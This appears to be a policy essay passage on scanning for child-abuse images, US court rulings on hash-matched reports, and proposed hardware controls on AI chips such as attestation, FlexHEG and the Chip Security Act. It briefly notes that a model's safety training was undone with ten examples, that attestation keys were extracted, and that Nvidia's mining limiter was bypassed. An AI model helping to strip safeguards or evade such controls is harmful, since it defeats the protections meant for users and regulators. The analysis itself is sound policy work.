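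Until late November, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. Ireland, which chairs the member states' side, has since proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) reports that the German Bar Association warned this could allow messages to be scanned on people's devices before encryption. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will stay in force.

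### Britain's plan to block nude pictures

In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children sending nude images. In September the government, by then under Andy Burnham, decided the companies had not done enough and announced it would legislate. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), phones would have to prevent anyone under 18 from taking, viewing or sending nude pictures in the camera and every app. The block would be on by default, and adults could remove it only by proving their age. Ministers say they will reconsider the law if companies introduce the block voluntarily.

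For children's accounts, Apple already has a milder version that blurs nude pictures in its messaging app and shows a warning. The check runs on the phone, and Apple does not learn the result. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a reader who points out that this feature protects children from nudity, whereas the European proposal is meant to catch adults who share abuse images.

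Mistakes do much less harm if a phone blocks a picture without reporting it. Mark would have had to prove that he was an adult, but he would have kept his account, and the police would not have read his messages. A 16-year-old who needed to send a doctor a photograph of a rash would have a more serious problem, because they could not remove the block by proving their age.

The block could also work against AI images, because a nudity classifier can detect nudity in new pictures. Most of the suspects in South Korea's deepfake cases were teenagers, and a phone with the block would stop them from viewing or sending a fake nude picture of a classmate. They could still use a computer without the block, or an adult's phone.

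The government's main concern is blackmail. The IWF's service for removing children's pictures received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. In 2024, 91% of the abuse reports it dealt with involved pictures that children had taken of themselves. A block in the camera could stop some of those pictures being taken, which neither hash matching nor prosecution can do.

Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reports that child-safety groups support the plan but privacy experts worry about scanning. Adults who wanted an unrestricted phone would have to prove their age, which may mean giving an identity document to a company. Once every phone had a compulsory classifier, a later government could require the classifier to report what it found.

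### Finding hidden abuse and searching everyone

Child-protection organisations argue that scanning finds abuse that would otherwise go unreported. Victims are often too young to complain, and the adults who exchange the pictures have no reason to. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), 247 organisations call detection at scale "indispensable". They have some evidence. When Facebook stopped scanning European users' messages in December 2020 because of doubts about its legality, reports to NCMEC from the EU fell by more than half over the following months. The fall shows how many reports depend on scanning, but not how many led the police to a child. The lapse in 2026 was a poor test because the largest companies kept scanning.

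Those organisations also point to the growing amount of new material. The Commission says reports of newly created abuse images rose more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI. Even a classifier that makes many mistakes might lead police to a child who is still being abused, whereas a match with an old picture often leads only to someone who collects such images.

Many computer scientists think the technology is not good enough. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* summarises a 2025 letter warning that small changes to a picture can defeat the best detectors, and that the detectors produce too many false alarms when used on hundreds of millions of people. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, a page by the campaigner Breyer (2026), reports that nearly 600 scientists signed another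 letter before the December talks.

An earlier letter warned that someone could frame people or swamp the police by sending harmless-looking pictures whose hashes match those of illegal ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* compared this to flooding fire departments with false alarms, and said that the tools had already helped the Centre remove millions of images. That experience is good evidence for matching known pictures on public websites, but much weaker evidence for using classifiers to search private messages.

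Civil-liberties groups would object even if the software never made a mistake. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before they search that person's belongings, but these systems search everybody. The German Bar Association argues that letting companies choose whether to scan does not solve this, because their users have not consented. The association would allow searches only with a judge's order, against named suspects and for known material.

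Matching known pictures on a company's own servers seems justified, because it makes few mistakes and produces many useful reports. Using classifiers to report people for their private photographs is much harder to defend at current error rates. Both methods can help with AI images when offenders share them, as Steven Anderegg allegedly did on Instagram. But they wouldn't affect someone who generates pictures on a desktop computer and keeps them there, unless governments extended scanning from phones to every computer.

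### American courts on companies that scan and report

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. Because companies are free to decide whether to look for abuse images, courts have generally treated their scanning as a private search, which needs no warrant. In mid-2026 the Seventh Circuit added another reason when Adam Blocker challenged a search of his Dropbox files. It held that he had effectively consented to Dropbox's conduct by accepting its terms of service, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June*.

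If a company's employee has looked at a picture, a police officer may look at it too without a warrant. Courts disagree about files that the company identified only by a hash match and nobody opened. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits let an officer open such a file without a warrant, but the Second and Ninth Circuits do not.

In September 2025, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Wisconsin sided with the Second and Ninth Circuits in *United States of America v. Peter Braun* (2025). Microsoft and Google had reported two pictures from Braun's internet address without anyone opening them. A state agent looked at the pictures and used what he saw to get a warrant for Braun's home. Police found discs on which Braun had allegedly recorded his online contact with young girls. The judge excluded the evidence because the agent had needed a warrant to open the files. The judge accepted that a reliable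 match can justify a warrant, but the agent's application had not mentioned matching.

The warrant requirement protects people against false matches and puts little burden on the police, who could usually have obtained the warrant. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning understates how much the requirement matters for perceptual hashes. The court relied on the claim that common hash methods "catalogue every pixel". That is true of exact hashes, but perceptual hashes allow for differences between images. A classifier's flag is even less certain, so police would have a weaker argument for opening, without a warrant, a suspected AI image that no one at the company had viewed.

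These rulings also make it risky for Congress to order phone makers to scan. Courts treat scans as private searches largely because companies choose to run them. If the law required scanning, defendants could argue that Apple or Google was searching on the government's behalf without a warrant or any suspicion, and courts might exclude the evidence.

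## Limits built into AI chips

Phone scanning would miss pictures that stay on a desktop computer, but a control in the computer's processor could in principle apply whenever anyone runs a model. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies first developed for video games and that do thousands of calculations at once. Proposals for controls focus on the expensive GPUs in data centres rather than the cheaper ones in home computers.

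### What a chip could check

A chip could help to show where it is. TechSpot describes a method in which the chip exchanges messages with a distant server, which measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

(10 × 200) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but nobody can make the signal travel faster. Cables rarely follow a straight line, so the method usually identifies only the country.

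An AI chip could require a licence, a signed file that names the chip's owner and has an expiry date. The chip could check the licence offline and slow down or stop once the licence expired, but it couldn't identify the person using it.

A chip could also count the operations in a job. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a count could reveal training runs that a company had not reported. But it would be almost no help in detecting misuse of a finished model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs about 7 billion operations for each token, so a 700-token phishing email takes about 5 trillion. A criminal could generate two trillion such emails before reaching the EU threshold. Removing a model's safeguards also takes little computation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten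 examples, for less than $0.20.

Finally, a chip could refuse to load any model without an approved signature, much as games consoles refuse unlicensed games. Whoever approved the model would sign its hash. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the chip would block a model that someone had altered to make abuse images. It would also block every version that a hospital, university or hobbyist had adapted for a lawful purpose, until someone approved it.

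### How attestation works

A regulator who relies on any of these checks needs to know that the owner hasn't switched them off. Attestation provides that assurance in six steps:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of its own software before running it.
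3. A remote party, such as a customer or regulator, sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with its secret key.
5. The remote party uses the certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. It also checks the random number, so that an old answer won't pass, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the remote party acts on the result, for example by sending a key that unlocks an encrypted model.

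This shows which software a genuine chip was running at that moment. It doesn't show whether the software has flaws or what the owner is using it for.

Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with attestation since its H100 generation. Attestation is mainly meant to let customers check that a cloud company cannot read their data, but a government could also use it to check on the customers.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

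A more ambitious design puts a second processor beside each AI chip to check or restrict its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this design FlexHEG. The second processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and could read all data entering or leaving the chip. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key, and could permanently disable the AI chip.

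The design is flexible because its rules are updatable software. The rules could restrict a chip to certain places, require a licence for very large jobs, or make a developer run safety tests during training. The chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months. The owner could set the rules, or a group of governments could set them together, with each having to agree.

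The most useful application against misuse is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer would encrypt a model so that it ran only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place. Customers could use it privately on their own hardware but could not copy or alter it. This is a promising compromise between a hosted model and an open-weight one, but it works only if the developer never publishes the weights unencrypted.

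No chipmaker appears to sell FlexHEGs, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding parts to existing chips or changing only their firmware or software.

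### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to requiring any of this is the Chip Security Act, which eight members of the House of Representatives introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of export-controlled chips to China. Gomes cites a Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's supporters, originally wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later and much milder text that the bill's sponsor filed in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require verification that exported chips have not gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose inspections, declarations by a trusted company, location checks or some other method. It could also keep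 a register of each exported chip's location and user. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to chips, and it exempts chips inside the United States and those not meant for data centres.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler could know when to expect one. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording supports the objection.

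A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In December the House added it to the final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia already offers customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a chip is in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*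 cites two sources who say that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes of location checks run on Nvidia's H100. The basic method therefore seems feasible, although nobody has shown how well it works against smugglers on a large scale.

Even a perfect location check would do little about misuse. It could show that a chip was in Malaysia rather than China, but not that somebody in Malaysia was using it to write ransomware. The register might help police trace a privately owned server. If the chip belonged to a cloud company, police would still need the company's records to find the customer.

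### Which machines can run which models

A computer needs enough memory to hold a model's weights. The amount is roughly

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but users can compress a model to about 4 bits per weight with some loss of quality. The table uses well-known models from 2025. Newer models with the same number of weights need about the same memory.

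| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2 GB | Recent phone |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 11 GB | Home computer with 16 GB |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | Powerful desktop, or one data-centre chip |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | Very expensive desktop, or one server |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | One server |

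These figures exclude the extra memory a model needs while it runs, which grows with the length of the text. Image models are often smaller. The original Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights and runs on an ordinary laptop.

In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory for about $9,500, enough to run a compressed copy of R1 slowly. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB, so it can hold Kimi K2 even at 8 bits per weight. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and uses about 10 kilowatts, so most people who need one rent it. One person can run a model of this size on a single machine, but training it or serving thousands of users at once takes a whole data centre.

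A rule on data-centre chips therefore could not affect most of the misuse already before the courts, such as sexual images of classmates or children, or scam messages, which a small language model can write. It might affect people who use the largest models to find software flaws, or who run many copies at once to attack many targets. Those attacks can do far more damage, so the rule could still be worthwhile. However, a well-funded group could buy older chips without the control. Any advantage over ordinary criminals would also be temporary, because consumer graphics cards quickly catch up with data-centre chips.

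### Hardware controls in place of limits on access

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued in April 2026 that governments should rely on controls built into chips instead of restricting who can download a model. Most countries lack the hardware to train an advanced model, so open-weight models are one of their few ways to avoid depending on foreign providers. Gomes expects download restrictions to push users towards informal channels and providers with less oversight.

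Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on chips that had passed attestation, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also have to report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some functions if they missed a report.

The argument against access limits is fairly convincing, but these rules would not fill the gap. A record of large training runs would miss the ten-example fine-tuning that Gomes describes, because it takes so little computing. The rule against copying has a more basic problem. People can run weights published as an ordinary file on any chip that lacks the control. A developer could instead encrypt the weights for approved chips, but then outsiders could no longer freely study or adapt the model, which is much of the reason for publishing it.

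Gomes accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years, and compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments could tolerate old refrigerators because each did only a little harm, but a single uncontrolled server may be all an attacker needs.

Gomes also acknowledges that compressed models run on consumer hardware, and recommends legal liability and other safeguards alongside the chips. But a government would have to put controls in home computers to reach private misuse through hardware.

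### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop people from using its gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency. The GeForce RTX 3060, released in February 2021, detected Ethereum mining and slowed it by about half. Miners were buying up gaming cards during a shortage, and Nvidia wanted more of the cards to go to gamers. It also began selling separate cards for miners. Nvidia said the chip, firmware and driver (the software that connects the card to the computer) checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

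Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that left the limit out. The company strengthened the design and extended it to newly made versions of other cards in May. Miners found ways to recover part of the lost speed that summer. In early 2022, hackers who broke into Nvidia's network demanded that the company remove the limit, and in May a mining company released software that restored all of the lost speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which left the limit without a purpose, and users found the following month that a new driver no longer applied it.

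The limit lasted about 20 months and was fully effective for much less time, even though Nvidia had several advantages that an AI control would lack. Nvidia made both the chip and the driver. Mining also repeats one distinctive calculation billions of times, so the card could detect it without any information about the owner. An image model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it draws a landscape or an abuse image, so a gaming card would have to analyse the picture or the request to tell them apart.

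Miners also had a strong financial reason to defeat the limit. Most people who misuse image models have less money and skill than miners, but they would only need to download a bypass that someone else had written.

### Control over other people's computers

A chip that stops working without a licence or an update gives someone other than its owner lasting power over it. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use such controls to shut down research or businesses they dislike, and that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Nvidia also fears losing foreign customers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues in response that checking a chip's location by signal delay requires no backdoor. This is a good answer for location checks, but it doesn't address licences that can expire.

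The control may also have flaws. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An owner with such a key could forge attestations. Attestation works well for a customer checking on a distant cloud company, but a government would be using it against the person who has the machine. FlexHEG's sealed enclosure is meant to solve this problem, but a false alarm could make it erase or destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

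Location checks could also cast suspicion on honest companies. If the government checked a million exported chips each month and 0.1% failed to respond because of faulty connections, officials would receive 1,000 false reports of missing chips a month. However, the June text of the Chip Security Act allows companies reasonable time to repair a fault before they have to report it, and an inquiry to a data centre is much less intrusive than a search of someone's home.

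Petrie and colleagues have a serious reply to privacy concerns. The guarantee processor could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount, the data or the model. They want the whole design to be open to inspection, and they want no one to be able to remotely trigger the part that destroys secrets after tampering. They also suggest that some uses could stay allowed whatever rules came later. Gomes would add public logs of every enforcement action, expiry dates for the rules, and a requirement that several parties approve any restriction.

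Limits built into chips could work well for checking a number, such as the size of a training run, but they help less when a rule depends on what somebody writes or draws. The processor could keep a request secret from the government, but it would still have to classify the request as allowed or forbidden. An owner whose request it wrongly blocked might have to reveal a private document to appeal.

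The power to approve models is harder to protect from abuse. A government that controlled the list of signatures could exclude a foreign competitor's model or one that answered political questions too freely. Requiring several countries to agree would make such abuse less likely, but would slow approval of the small, specialised versions that make open-weight models useful. Location checks on exported data-centre chips seem reasonable because they affect relatively few owners and reveal little about what those owners do. Requiring approval for every model on a home computer would burden millions of lawful users, and offenders could keep using the computers they already have.
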